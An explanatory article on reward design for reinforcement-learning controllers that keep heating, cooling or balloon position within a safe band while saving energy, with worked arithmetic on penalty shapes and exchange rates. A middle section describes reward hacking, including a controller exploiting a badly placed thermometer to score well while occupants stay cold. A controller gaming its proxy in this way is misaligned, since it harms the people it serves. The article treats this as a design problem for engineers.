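# Reward design for control within a safe band on a limited resource: trade-offs, gaming and checks

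## How a reward tells a controller to stay in a safe band and save a resource

A controller is a device or program that measures the state of some equipment and adjusts the equipment in response. Many controllers must keep a quantity inside a safe band, the range in which it should stay, while using little of a scarce resource. For example, a heating system must keep a room warm without wasting electricity, and a high-altitude balloon must stay near a ground station without draining its battery. These goals conflict because the surest way to stay inside the band is usually to use more of the resource. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, the designer expresses both goals in a single number, the reward. A training procedure then searches for the behavior that collects the most reward over time.

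### The control loop

Suppose a room with one electric heater should never fall below 20 °C in winter. Every ten minutes the controller reads the thermometer and sets the heater's power. During training it also receives a reward for the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a setting in each situation. A policy can be as simple as "heat whenever the room is below 20.5 °C", but in current research it is usually a neural network. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained networks to run the heating and cooling of eight simulated zones in Morocco. Every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, each network takes in 84 numbers, including temperatures, weather, occupancy and power use, and outputs 16, a heating setpoint and a cooling setpoint for each zone.

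The training procedure lets the policy act, records the rewards that follow, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Most training happens in a simulator because trial and error in an occupied building is costly (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*).

The procedure maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, and not the reward at any one step. Designers usually discount the later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

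return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Ziadi and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. With ten-minute steps, a reward one hour away counts about 94% as much as an immediate one, and a reward one day away about 24% as much. This gives the controller a strong incentive to prepare for the next few hours and a much weaker one to prepare for next week.

### A penalty for leaving the band and a charge for the resource

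The band penalty is the part of the reward that deals with safety. It is zero inside the band and grows as the quantity moves further outside. For the heated room, 20 °C and 22 °C both carry no penalty, 19 °C carries a penalty of one degree and 18 °C a penalty of two. The penalty applies at every step, so the total for an excursion (a period outside the band) is larger the further the quantity strays and the longer it stays outside.

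The resource term accounts for electricity use, and a designer can include it in the reward in either of two ways. The more common way is to subtract a fixed amount for each unit used, so that each unit lowers the reward equally whether the room is warm or cold. The other is to multiply the reward by a factor below 1 whenever the heater runs. Suppose the controller earns 1 for every step inside the band and less outside it, and the factor is 0.95. Heating then lowers the reward by 0.05 when the room is inside the band, but by only 0.02 when the room is so cold that the step earns 0.4. Multiplication works only if the reward is positive. A factor of 0.95 would turn a penalty of −1 into −0.95, so the controller would gain by running the heater.

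### The standard building reward

Research on buildings has largely settled on the subtracted form. Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024), in *Sinergym*, present an open-source testbed for training controllers on simulated buildings, and its default reward is typical:

reward = −w·a·P − (1 − w)·b·D

Here P is the heating and cooling power in watts, and D is how many degrees the temperature is outside the band, or zero if it is inside. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much energy matters relative to comfort. The constants a and b convert watts and degrees into plain numbers of comparable size. Neither part can be positive, so the best possible score is zero, which the controller gets when it uses no power and the temperature stays within the band.

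The *Rewards* page of the Sinergym software's documentation gives default values of 0.5 for w, 0.0001 per watt for a and 1 per degree for b. With those values, a single step in the heated room produces the following rewards.

| Room temperature | Heater off | Heater at 2,000 W |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C | 0 | −0.1 |
| 19 °C | −0.5 | −0.6 |

In both rows, running the heater lowers the immediate reward. Even in a cold room, heating improves the reward only in later steps, which is why the return matters.

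Suppose the room is at 20.2 °C. It loses 0.2 degrees every ten minutes with the heater off and holds steady with the heater at 1,500 W. A controller that looked only one step ahead would leave the heater off, since the room would still be at 20.0 °C and the reward would be 0 instead of −0.075. Over an hour, though, steady heating is better. Its discounted penalties add up to about −0.44, compared with about −1.45 for leaving the heater off, which lets the room fall to 19.0 °C. Letting the room drift down to 20.0 °C and holding it there is better than either, because keeping it 0.2 degrees warmer uses more power without increasing the reward.

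Other versions keep this structure but change its parts. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a version in which the energy charge follows the hourly electricity price and the band penalty adds up the degrees outside the band across all zones. Google's *Reward Functions*, the documentation of a building-control package, describes a reward that starts with the dollar value of occupants' productivity, which falls as the temperature leaves the band, and subtracts weighted terms for energy cost and carbon emissions. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024), the paper behind that package, scales each of the reward's three parts to between −1 and 0, then adds them using weights that reflect the building operator's preferences.

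*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) uses w = 0.5 for most of its experiments as a complete balance between comfort and power, assuming that the scaling constants are right. They are not obviously right for the heated room. Running the 2,000 W heater at full power incurs the same penalty as being a fifth of a degree too cold, so comfort dominates even though the weights are equal. For a large office drawing 200,000 W, the same formula would give an energy penalty of 10 per step, the same as for a room 20 degrees too cold. The constants and the weight together set the exchange rate, which is the amount of resource use that carries the same penalty as a given excursion from the band.

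Sinergym's *Rewards* therefore tells users to update the constants when they change buildings. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark that spans many buildings, derives them from the building type and the performance of a baseline controller, so one weight can represent roughly the same trade-off in every building. Unlike the standard comfort term, its comfort term has no band. It penalizes the squared distance from a target temperature, so even a small deviation lowers the reward.

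### The same pattern in other fields

In data-centre cooling, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues weigh staying within a band of 16 to 27 °C against the cooling plant's power draw. In a car cabin, *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) applies a penalty of 1 whenever the temperature the occupant feels is outside 24 ± 1 °C, and adds a scaled penalty for energy use. In insulin dosing, the band is a range of blood glucose, commonly 70 to 180 mg/dL, and a designer can add a penalty for each unit of insulin.

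Balloon station-keeping has the same structure as heating. The task is to stay within 50 km of a ground station, but the balloon has no engine to move it sideways, so it changes altitude to find a wind blowing the right way. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator from Google, the balloon descends by pumping air into its envelope, which takes power, and ascends by releasing air, which takes almost none. Solar panels power the pump by day. At night the pump runs on a battery that also powers the communication equipment, so a controller that manoeuvres freely in the evening may be unable to steer before dawn. Google Research's *The Balloon Learning Environment* mentions one learned strategy, which is to descend in the afternoon, while solar power is available, and so store potential energy for the night.

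A reward for such a balloon can follow the building formula closely. *Proximal Exploration of Venus Volcanism with Teams of Autonomous Buoyancy-Controlled Balloons* (2023) rewards being within 50 km of a detected eruption and subtracts an energy penalty for every metre of altitude change. The balloon in *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues, 2023) rises by dropping sand and sinks by venting helium, and it can replace neither in flight. Its reward has no resource term. The reward is 1 within 50 km, drops sharply beyond that, then fades with distance. The controller can instead save sand and helium through its actions, because it chooses both a new altitude and how quickly to reach it, and the speed affects how much it uses.

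### The goal, the written reward and the behaviour

A designer begins with a goal, such as comfortable occupants and a modest electricity bill. No sensor measures comfort directly, so the designer writes a formula from quantities that sensors do measure. This formula is the proxy reward, which the training procedure optimises. The trained controller's behaviour can differ from both the goal and the proxy reward. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind call the goal the ideal specification, the proxy reward the design specification, and the behaviour the revealed specification. Analytics India Magazine reports their shorthand for these as the "wishes", the "blueprint" and the "behaviour".

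The formula a controller optimises can differ from its designers' goal, even in careful work. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted to maximise the share of time that a balloon spends within 50 km of its station. Their controller plans ahead with a model of the balloon and the wind, without reinforcement learning, and improves a plan by small adjustments. A count of time within 50 km can't guide those adjustments, because moving from 80 km to 79 km leaves the count unchanged. The controller therefore minimises the squared distance from the station, plus a penalty that starts when the battery falls to around 10% of capacity.

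Minimizing the sum of squared distances does not always maximize time within the radius. A balloon that spends two steps at 49 km stays within the radius throughout, and its squared distances add up to 4,802. A balloon that spends one step directly over the station and the next at 60 km is within the radius for only half the time, but its total is 3,600, which counts as the better result. This mismatch did little harm in simulation, where the planner kept the balloon within the radius for up to 24% more time than a leading controller trained by reinforcement learning. A proxy that ranks some outcomes wrongly can still produce good control if the controller seldom encounters those cases.

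A controller's behaviour depends on its learning algorithm as well as its reward formula. Ziadi and colleagues trained two controllers on the same reward, with a band of 20 to 26 °C, using the standard learning algorithms PPO and SAC. Over a simulated year, the PPO controller used 8,126 kWh and had at least one zone outside the band 15.4% of the time, while the SAC controller used 6,034 kWh and had at least one zone outside the band 37.8% of the time. A simple rule-based controller did worse than both on energy and temperature, at 8,330 kWh and 46.6%. Unless the two trained controllers earned the same total reward, at least one fell short of the highest total possible, so an occupant who judged the reward by living with one of them would also be judging the learning algorithm.

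A proxy reward is misspecified when it ranks some behaviours differently from the way the designer would. Nearly every practical reward is misspecified to some degree. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits this mismatch to score well on the proxy reward while serving the intended goal badly. For example, if the thermometer in the heated room hung just above the heater, short bursts of heat would keep the reading at 20 °C for very little electricity while the far side of the room sat at 17 °C. The controller would score very well even though the occupants were cold. A controller that let the whole room freeze would not be reward hacking, because its score would be terrible too. It would need more or better training, but the reward could stay as it is.

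Researchers have recorded some plain instances of gaming, but real cases are often harder to classify. In the data-centre example of Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, the simple controllers kept temperatures well inside the band. The learned controllers let temperatures run close to the band's limit, where there is still no comfort penalty and cooling uses less energy, and saved 15–18% of the energy in several months of the year. If the servers are equally safe anywhere between 16 and 27 °C, this is what the designer asked for. But if the designer also wanted some margin in case a cooling unit failed, the reward formula omitted that requirement, and the saving came partly from reducing the margin.

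Designers disagree about how to handle the gap. Some would put everything in one reward, with a large penalty for dangerous excursions. Others would keep the limits out of the reward, and either impose them as constraints that the policy must meet whatever its score or leave them to separate equipment. For example, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an air-handling controller whose reward depends only on temperature, while a fixed rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. Still others treat a written reward as only evidence of the designer's goal, and think a controller should stay uncertain about that goal in situations the designer did not have in mind when writing the reward.

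## How the formula sets the price of leaving the band

Designers rarely write down the exchange rate, which is how much resource use the reward treats as equal to an excursion from the band. This rate depends on the shape of the penalty as well as on the weights, and for a simple heated room a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find it.

### Four penalties for one cold room

Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors and the safe band has a floor of 20 °C. The heater uses 0.1 kWh per hour for each degree it keeps the room above the outdoor temperature. Holding the room at 20 °C therefore takes 2 kWh per hour, and holding it at 15 °C takes 1.5 kWh per hour. With the heater off, the room settles at 0 °C and the heater uses no energy. Each kWh lowers the reward by 1, so penalties can also be expressed in kWh. For now, the example covers only the long run, after the temperature has settled.

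A room that settles d degrees below the floor uses 2 − 0.1·d kWh per hour. The best policy makes the sum of this and the band penalty as small as possible. It never holds the room above the floor, because the extra heat would cost energy without removing any penalty. Below the floor, everything depends on how the penalty grows with d. These are the hourly penalties for four common shapes, each with a weight of 1:

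| Degrees below the floor | Linear | Squared | Fixed | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 147 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 22,025 |

A linear penalty charges w for each degree-hour, meaning one degree outside the band for one hour (also called a kelvin-hour). The total is

cost per hour = 2 − 0.1·d + w·d = 2 + (w − 0.1)·d

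Each degree of cooling saves 0.1 kWh and adds w in penalty. If w is 0.09, every degree of cooling lowers the total, so the best policy is to turn the heater off and let the room fall to 0 °C, for a total of 1.8 instead of 2. If w is 0.11, every degree of cooling raises the total, so the best policy is to hold the room at exactly 20 °C. No weight makes 19 °C the single best temperature. A designer who gradually lowers w to get a slightly cooler room and a slightly smaller bill will see no change until the heating turns off. The jump is somewhat less abrupt in real buildings, because the energy needed for one more degree is seldom constant.

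With a squared penalty, the total is 2 − 0.1·d + w·d², which is smallest at d = 0.05/w. A weight of 0.1 leaves the room half a degree too cold, and a weight of 1 leaves it 0.05 degrees too cold. The shortfall never quite disappears, because the first small fraction of a degree below the floor carries almost no penalty but saves energy at the full rate. The advantage is that the designer can adjust the shortfall gradually by changing the weight. The designer can also correct for it by writing a higher floor into the formula. With w at 0.1, a written floor of 20.5 °C holds the room at 20 °C.

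A fixed penalty subtracts k from the reward for every hour outside the band, however far outside. Only two policies are then worth comparing: holding 20 °C, which subtracts 2 per hour when it is 0 °C outdoors, and turning the heater off, which subtracts k. The controller keeps the room in the band only if k exceeds 2. This threshold depends on all the energy needed to hold 20 °C, so it rises in cold weather. At −10 °C outdoors, holding 20 °C takes 3 kWh per hour, so a controller with k = 2.5 would keep the room warm at 0 °C but turn the heater off at −10 °C, when the occupants need heat most. The threshold for a linear penalty is 0.1 at both temperatures because it depends only on the energy needed for the last degree.

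The fixed penalty also doesn't reward a partial return to the band. The total penalty is k + 1.5 for a room at 15 °C and k + 1.9 for a room at 19 °C, and both are worse than leaving the room unheated. If the heater were too weak to get past 19 °C, the best policy would be to leave it off.

An exponential penalty, w·(e^d − 1), has the same slope at the floor as the linear one, so it also holds the room at exactly 20 °C when w is above 0.1. With a smaller weight, the room cools until the penalty's slope equals the saving per degree. This happens at ln(0.1/w) degrees below the floor, or 2.3 degrees for w = 0.01.

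Linear and exponential penalties differ most for large excursions. Under a linear penalty, five hours at one degree too cold incur the same total penalty as one hour at five degrees too cold. Under the exponential penalty, the single hour incurs 17 times as much as the five hours. Sinergym offers an exponential version of its reward to penalise temperatures far from the band more heavily. But one hour at ten degrees too cold, perhaps because someone left a door open, then incurs as much penalty as nearly 18 months at one degree too cold. A few such hours can dominate the training data and obscure what the controller might learn about ordinary days.

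### The threshold for an exact penalty

If the linear penalty per degree is above a threshold, it leads to the same policy as a rule that the room must never fall below 20 °C. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. The threshold is the rule's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much raising the floor by one degree increases the minimum energy use. Raising it from 20 to 21 °C adds 0.1 kWh per hour, so the multiplier is 0.1.

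If the rule is replaced by a charge of 0.1 for each degree below 20 °C and a credit of 0.1 for each degree above it, the charge and credit exactly cancel the change in the heating bill, so no temperature beats 20 °C. A linear penalty with w above 0.1 raises the charge and drops the credit, which makes every other temperature strictly worse than 20 °C. The same reasoning works for any problem in which a multiplier exists that makes the constrained optimum unbeatable in this way, as it does for well-behaved convex problems. It fails for the squared penalty, whose slope is zero at the floor, so the temperature falls below the floor until the slope, 2·w·d, reaches 0.1.

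An exact penalty only has to exceed the multiplier under all operating conditions, so the designer doesn't need to know the multiplier precisely. Variable prices make this harder. Suppose electricity costs $0.10 per kWh at night and $0.40 in the early evening. The multiplier is then 1 cent per degree-hour at night and 4 cents in the evening, so a penalty of 2 cents is high enough only at night. Some training procedures adjust the multiplier automatically until the policy meets the limit.

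The threshold also assumes that the controller can hold the temperature exactly. In practice, wind, sunshine and open doors change it unpredictably, and the controller can choose only the average. Raising the average slightly adds 0.1 per degree to the energy penalty. It also reduces the penalty for cold by w per degree, but only in the hours when the room is below the floor. The two effects balance when the room is below the floor for a fraction 0.1/w of the time. The room is therefore too cold 10% of the time with a weight of 1, and 1% of the time with a weight of 10. So even above the threshold, the weight determines how much margin the controller keeps.

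### Rewards that multiply

Suppose instead that the formula multiplies the reward by a factthat falls as energy use rises. The heater can use up to 4 kWh per hour, the reward for each hour inside the band is 1, and the factor is (1 − E/4), where E is the energy used that hour in kWh. Staying at 20 °C uses 2 kWh per hour, so it scores 1 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.5 per hour.

Using energy reduces the reward less when the room is outside the band, where the reward is already lower, so heating the room back into the band carries a small penalty. But staying in the band is worthwhile only if it scores more than leaving the heater off outside it. If the reward outside the band is 0.4 at any temperature, holding the room at 20 °C is better when it is 0 °C outdoors, because it scores 0.5. At −10 °C outdoors, holding 20 °C scores only 0.25, so the best policy is to turn the heater off.

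A negative reward outside the band causes a worse problem. Suppose each hour outside earns −1 multiplied by the same factor, so idling scores −1, half power scores −0.5, and full power scores 0. This favours heating when the room is too cold, but also when it is too hot. A controller that looks far enough ahead may still turn the heater off, scoring −1 for a few hours while the room cools and then earning a positive score inside the band. But if it is 30 °C outdoors, turning the heater off can't bring the room back into the band, and full heating is the best policy over any horizon.

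The simplest way to avoid the reversal is to subtract the energy penalty from the reward. A designer who prefers to multiply can keep the reward positive everywhere, with a small positive value far outside the band. A value of exactly zero would remove the energy penalty there, since zero times any factor is zero. Another option is to multiply negative rewards by (1 + E/4), so that idling outside the band scores −1 and full power scores −2. Computing the reward at zero and full power below, inside and above the band is quick and exposes the error before training starts.

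### The Loon balloon reward

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew balloons that provided internet access until it closed in 2021. Its station-keeping reward is positive at every distance. Saunders and colleagues reuse its distance part, which is 1 within 50 km of the station and, at a distance of x km beyond that,

reward = 0.4 · 2^(−(x − 50)/h)

where h is the distance over which the reward halves. *How to Drive a Balloon*, an article about Loon's system, gives this as 100 km. A balloon just outside the radius therefore earns 0.4 per step, a balloon at 150 km earns 0.2, and one at 250 km earns 0.1.

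The formula combines a fixed penalty with a gentle slope. Crossing the 50 km line lowers the reward by 0.6, and drifting another 100 km lowers it by only 0.2 more. Saunders and colleagues say the drop is meant to keep a clear difference in value between inside and outside. The slope fixes the main weakness of a purely fixed penalty, because every kilometre back towards the station raises the reward a little. Unlike an exponential penalty, the formula also limits the influence of extreme excursions. The penalty for an hour at 150 km is only a third larger than for an hour just outside the radius, and the penalty can never exceed 1 per step.

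The distance reward is the same everywhere inside the radius, so it doesn't favour the centre, and *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation* (2024) found balloons flying along the boundary. Schuler, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried a variant that gives a reward of 2 within 25 km, which adds a second drop in reward as the balloon moves outward.

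Pasetsky and colleagues describe the reward in the Balloon Learning Environment as this distance formula plus a power regularisation term for safe power use, but they don't give the term's size or form. The form matters because it determines how much reward a balloon loses by pumping at each distance. If power use multiplies the distance reward, a pumping step at 150 km lowers the reward by a fifth as much as it does inside the radius, so a balloon that has drifted away loses little reward by manoeuvring to get back. If the formula subtracts a fixed penalty, pumping lowers the reward by the same amount everywhere. Far from the station, that penalty could outweigh the benefit of moving closer, since at 250 km being 10 km nearer adds only about 0.007 to the reward per step.

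Loon had reason to penalize power use because its communications equipment needed the same power. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Candido (2020), who was Loon's chief technology officer, describes power use as almost as important as staying in range. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller Perciatelli44 stayed in range more often than Loon's hand-designed controller and used less power. The hand-designed controller headed quickly for the station, often overshot and had to turn back. Perciatelli44 approached the station less often and drifted as passively as it could within the area. A reward that is flat inside the radius and penalizes power use would encourage this behavior. The test can't show how much of the difference came from the reward, because engineers also built the two controllers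 differently.

Reward earned outside the radius is a substantial part of a typical score. In simulated flights of 960 steps, Pasetsky and colleagues measured an average reward of 426 for Perciatelli44, which was within the radius for 31.8% of the time, or about 305 steps. Each of those steps earned at most 1, so at least 121 of the 426 points came from steps outside. Their own planner scored 513 and spent 39.4% of its time inside, although it minimised a different formula. They conclude that the Loon reward is a reasonable proxy for time within the radius, and that a mismatch between the two doesn't explain Perciatelli44's lower result.

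### Exchange rates in published rewards

The exchange rate in a reward formula is the amount of the resource that lowers the reward as much as a given excursion outside the band. With Sinergym's default values, one degree outside the band lowers the reward by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a power of P watts lowers it by 0.5 × 0.0001 × P. These are equal when P is 10,000, so one degree outside the band is equivalent to 10 kW of power, and one degree-hour is equivalent to 10 kWh.

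The default price of 10 kWh per degree-hour is 100 times the heated room's threshold of 0.1 kWh per degree-hour. The energy weight in Sinergym's formula would have to rise from 0.5 to above 0.99 before the best steady policy was to turn the heater off. A designer who tried weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on this room might conclude that the weight hardly matters. A large office that needs 200 kW to stay 20 degrees warmer than outdoors uses 10 kW per degree, which equals the default price. An office that leaked slightly more heat would need more than 10 kW per degree, and the same default reward would favour leaving it unheated.

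The exchange rate also changes proportionally more than the energy weight, because raising one weight lowers the other. An older version of the Sinergym documentation has an example with an energy weight of 0.1. With a linear penalty, that weight would make one degree worth 90 kW, while a weight of 0.9 would make it worth 1.1 kW, about an eightieth as much.

The penalty for a given temperature also depends on the season, because Sinergym uses separate comfort bands for winter and summer. The older documentation's example sets them at 20–23.5 °C and 23–26 °C. A room at 22 °C therefore carries no penalty on the last day of the winter period, but the next day it is one degree too cold and is penalized as much as 10 kW of power use.

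Another version of the reward counts comfort only during working hours, from 9 am to 7 pm by default. At other times it counts only energy, so leaving the band carries no penalty. If this means raising the energy weight from 0.5 to 1, each kWh is also penalized twice as heavily at 8 am as at 10 am. This gives the controller an incentive to put off warming the room until after people arrive.

The formula as printed in the documentation could mislead someone who copied it. It adds the distances from the room temperature to the upper and lower limits, with a note that the penalty is zero inside the band. For a room at 19 °C and a band of 20–23.5 °C, those distances add up to 5.5 degrees, but the accompanying description of the linear reward gives a discomfort of one degree. Programming the printed sum literally would make the penalty equivalent to 55 kW instead of 10 kW.

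*Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* states how its reward weighs comfort against energy. The reward subtracts 1 for each step outside the comfort band, and it also subtracts the energy use, in watts, divided by 30,000. Spending an extra 1% of the time in the band therefore raises the average reward by 0.01, the same as saving 300 W. Being comfortable all the time rather than never raises it as much as saving 30 kW. The controllers in the study used between 0.6 and 2 kW on average, so with this weighting energy would hardly count.

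The study's results suggest that its reward weighted discomfort differently from the stated formula. Under that formula, a cabin that is never comfortable and uses 2 kW should score about −1.07, but the reported averages go down to −2.9. All thirteen averages fit, to within 0.1, a penalty of about 2.1 per step outside the band and an energy divisor of 1,500. With those values, 1% of comfort is worth about 32 W, roughly a tenth of the stated figure. This is within the range of 10 to 316 W that the study tried when it compared energy divisors. Most increases in the weight on discomfort relative to energy raised both comfort and energy use, but some had the opposite effect, which the study attributes to imperfectly trained policies.

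The planner of Pasetsky and colleagues penalizes a low battery but not power use itself. The penalty approaches 2,500 as the battery empties, which equals the squared-distance penalty at 50 km. At 15% of capacity it equals the distance penalty at only 4 km, at 12% the penalty at 17 km, and at 10% the penalty at 35 km. Using power therefore adds almost no penalty until the battery is nearly empty, when the penalty rises steeply. In simulation the planner broke the battery safety limit 8.7 times per flight on average, compared with 22.1 times for Perciatelli44.

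### How time changes the price

The calculations so far left out how the room reaches its final temperature. Suppose warming the air, walls and furniture by one degree stores 1 kWh of heat. Letting the room cool by one degree and keeping it there saves that 1 kWh once, at the start, and 0.1 kWh in every later hour, when the penalty of w per hour also applies. Without discounting, the one-off saving becomes negligible over a long enough period.

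Discounting gives weight to the one-off saving from using up stored heat. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, a reward of 1 per hour for ever is worth only about 17 in total, so saving 1 kWh immediately is worth as much as saving 0.06 kWh every hour from then on. As a result, the minimum weight at which the linear penalty protects the band rises from 0.1 to 0.16. A weight of 0.13 would protect the band if the future counted fully, but with this discount factor the best policy is to use up the stored heat and let the room go cold.

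A fixed penalty can now produce opposite behaviour from different starting points, for example when k = 2.5 and the heater can warm the room almost at once. In a room that starts at 20 °C, holding the temperature reduces the reward by 2 per hour and leaving the band reduces it by 2.5, so the controller stays in the band. In a room that starts at 10 °C, returning to the band uses 10 kWh immediately and then reduces the hourly loss of reward by 0.5, which is worth only about 8.3 after discounting, so the controller doesn't heat the room.

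The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. In the *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* study, training lasted 200,000 episodes of 500 steps, or about 6.3 simulated years, so each step was about two seconds long. The discount factor was also 0.99. In the heated room, using two-second steps with that factor would raise the linear threshold from 0.1 to about 18. The effect is smaller in a car cabin, which stores much less heat than a room, but shortening the time step without changing the discount factor still makes the controller far more short-sighted.

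Storage also lets a controller use the resource now and benefit later. The heated room loses about 10% of any extra stored heat per hour, so the controller must add 1.35 kWh now to have 1 kWh left in three hours. Without discounting, heating early pays if electricity will cost more than 1.35 times as much in three hours, provided the room stays below its upper limit. With the discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, the later price must be more than 1.62 times the current price, because the later savings are discounted.

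Using battery power can reduce later reward even if the reward has no resource term. A balloon that drains its battery in the evening can't steer before dawn, so it loses reward then. Using power reduces later reward only a little on a sunny afternoon with a full battery, but much more at dusk. The controller can learn this only if later rewards count. With three-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, an hour at the station just before dawn counts 9% as much as an hour there twelve hours earlier.

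Pasetsky and colleagues varied their planner's planning horizon from 90 minutes to 24 hours. Time within the radius rose as the horizon grew to 12 hours and fell at 24 hours. Only the 90-minute planner did worse than Perciatelli44. A short horizon leaves out both the later consequences of an empty battery and later winds, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The decline at 24 hours may come from the planner's wind model, which assumes the current winds persist.

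The end of an episode, the period after which a training run stops and restarts, also acts as a horizon, because heat left in the room at that point adds nothing to the score. With a linear penalty of 1 per degree-hour, ten times the steady threshold, and no discounting, the best policy turns the heater off about an hour before the end and lets the room fall to 18 °C. At Sinergym's default penalty of 10 kWh per degree-hour, it turns the heater off only six minutes before the end, and the room falls by 0.2 degrees. Episodes in the Balloon Learning Environment last two days, so charge left in the battery at the end doesn't count toward the score, although Candido reports that Loon's balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days. Designers can add a value for whatever remains in storage, or have the training procedure estimate the rewards that would have followed if the episode had continued.

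Short episodes cause another problem when the penalty is fixed. According to the vehicle-cabin study, a very hot or cold cabin might need more than 500 steps to become comfortable, and every policy then looks equally bad. If the reward also penalizes energy use, doing nothing scores slightly better than the other policies. The study's range of starting temperatures was chosen with this limit in mind.

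Ending an episode early after a failure can also encourage the failure it was meant to discourage. If every reward is zero or negative, a failure that stops the episode also stops the penalties, so a controller facing many steps with large penalties would gain by failing quickly. The vehicle-cabin study prevents this by treating an out-of-range state as permanent and applying the worst penalty from then on. A positive reward such as Loon's does not create this incentive, because a controller that fails early loses all the reward it could still have earned.

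## The view that one weighted reward is enough

Many designers count the exchange rate as an advantage of the weighted reward, because it puts a number on a choice they have to make anyway. Suppose a designer can install one of four controllers in a house whose safe band starts at 20 °C, and simulations give these daily averages for the winter:

| Controller | Energy (kWh) | Excursion (degree-hours) |
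|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 48 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 6 |
| D | 26 | 12 |

A designer who picks B over A accepts one degree-hour of cold to save 12 kWh, so a degree-hour is worth at most 12 kWh to that designer. Picking B over D means using 22 kWh more to avoid 11 degree-hours, so a degree-hour is worth at least 2 kWh. If the reward subtracts both the energy used and w times the excursion, B scores highest of the four for any w between 2 and 12. On this view, someone who installs B without naming a weight has still chosen one in that range, and writing the weight down at least lets the occupants see and dispute it.

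The weighted problem also always has a solution. A rule that the house must never fall below 20 °C cannot be met on a night when the heater is too weak, so the designer must specify separately what the controller should do then. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, with a simulated house in Brussels that had heating but no cooling. A test period could begin outside the band, so no controller could obey the limits at every step. A weighted reward still ranks the options in such cases, since 19 °C carries a smaller penalty than 17 °C.

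Standard training algorithms maximise a single number, so they can use a weighted reward without modification. Ziadi and colleagues defend their linear penalty partly on the grounds that it changes with every fraction of a degree, which gives these algorithms a continuous signal to follow.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) offer the most ambitious defence, which extends well beyond heating. In *Reward is enough*, they hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their critics Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote two further claims from that paper. One is that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". The other is that a solution to the general problem also solves its special cases, which Silver and his co-authors say include multi-objective learning.

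### The reward hypothesis

These arguments rest on a claim that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, put forward in 2004. According to this reward hypothesis, every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are records of everything observed and done, and over lotteries between histories, since chance affects the outcome. They prove that a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action, can represent the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

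- Completeness: the designer can compare any two outcomes, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: a designer who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
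- Temporal indifference: adding the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that event.

The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for maximising expected utility, and they guarantee a score for each whole history. The fifth lets that score be split into rewards for single steps.

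A goal that involves counting violates the fifth condition. Suppose the occupants will tolerate three cold hours a week. Early in the week the designer would rather save energy than avoid a cold hour, but after three cold hours the designer would rather heat. The designer's preference between the same two futures depends on what came before, and a reward based only on the current temperature can't reflect that. Adding the number of cold hours so far to what the controller observes fixes the problem. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same kind of addition for goals that penalise variable results.

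That repair does not work for some other goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. A doctor who thinks that no saving of insulin could justify any added risk of a seizure has such a goal, because there is no rate at which the doctor would trade one for the other.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. For each kind, they proved that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express.

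One of their counterexamples is easy to adapt to a hot-water tank. The designer wants the controller to heat the tank exactly once a day, in either the morning or the evening, and the controller observes only whether it is morning or evening. Suppose there is no discounting and the reward is m for heating in the morning, e for heating in the evening, and zero for not heating. Both acceptable policies must earn more than never heating, so m and e must both be positive. But then heating twice earns m + e, more than either acceptable policy. The problem disappears if the controller can also observe whether it has already heated the tank that day.

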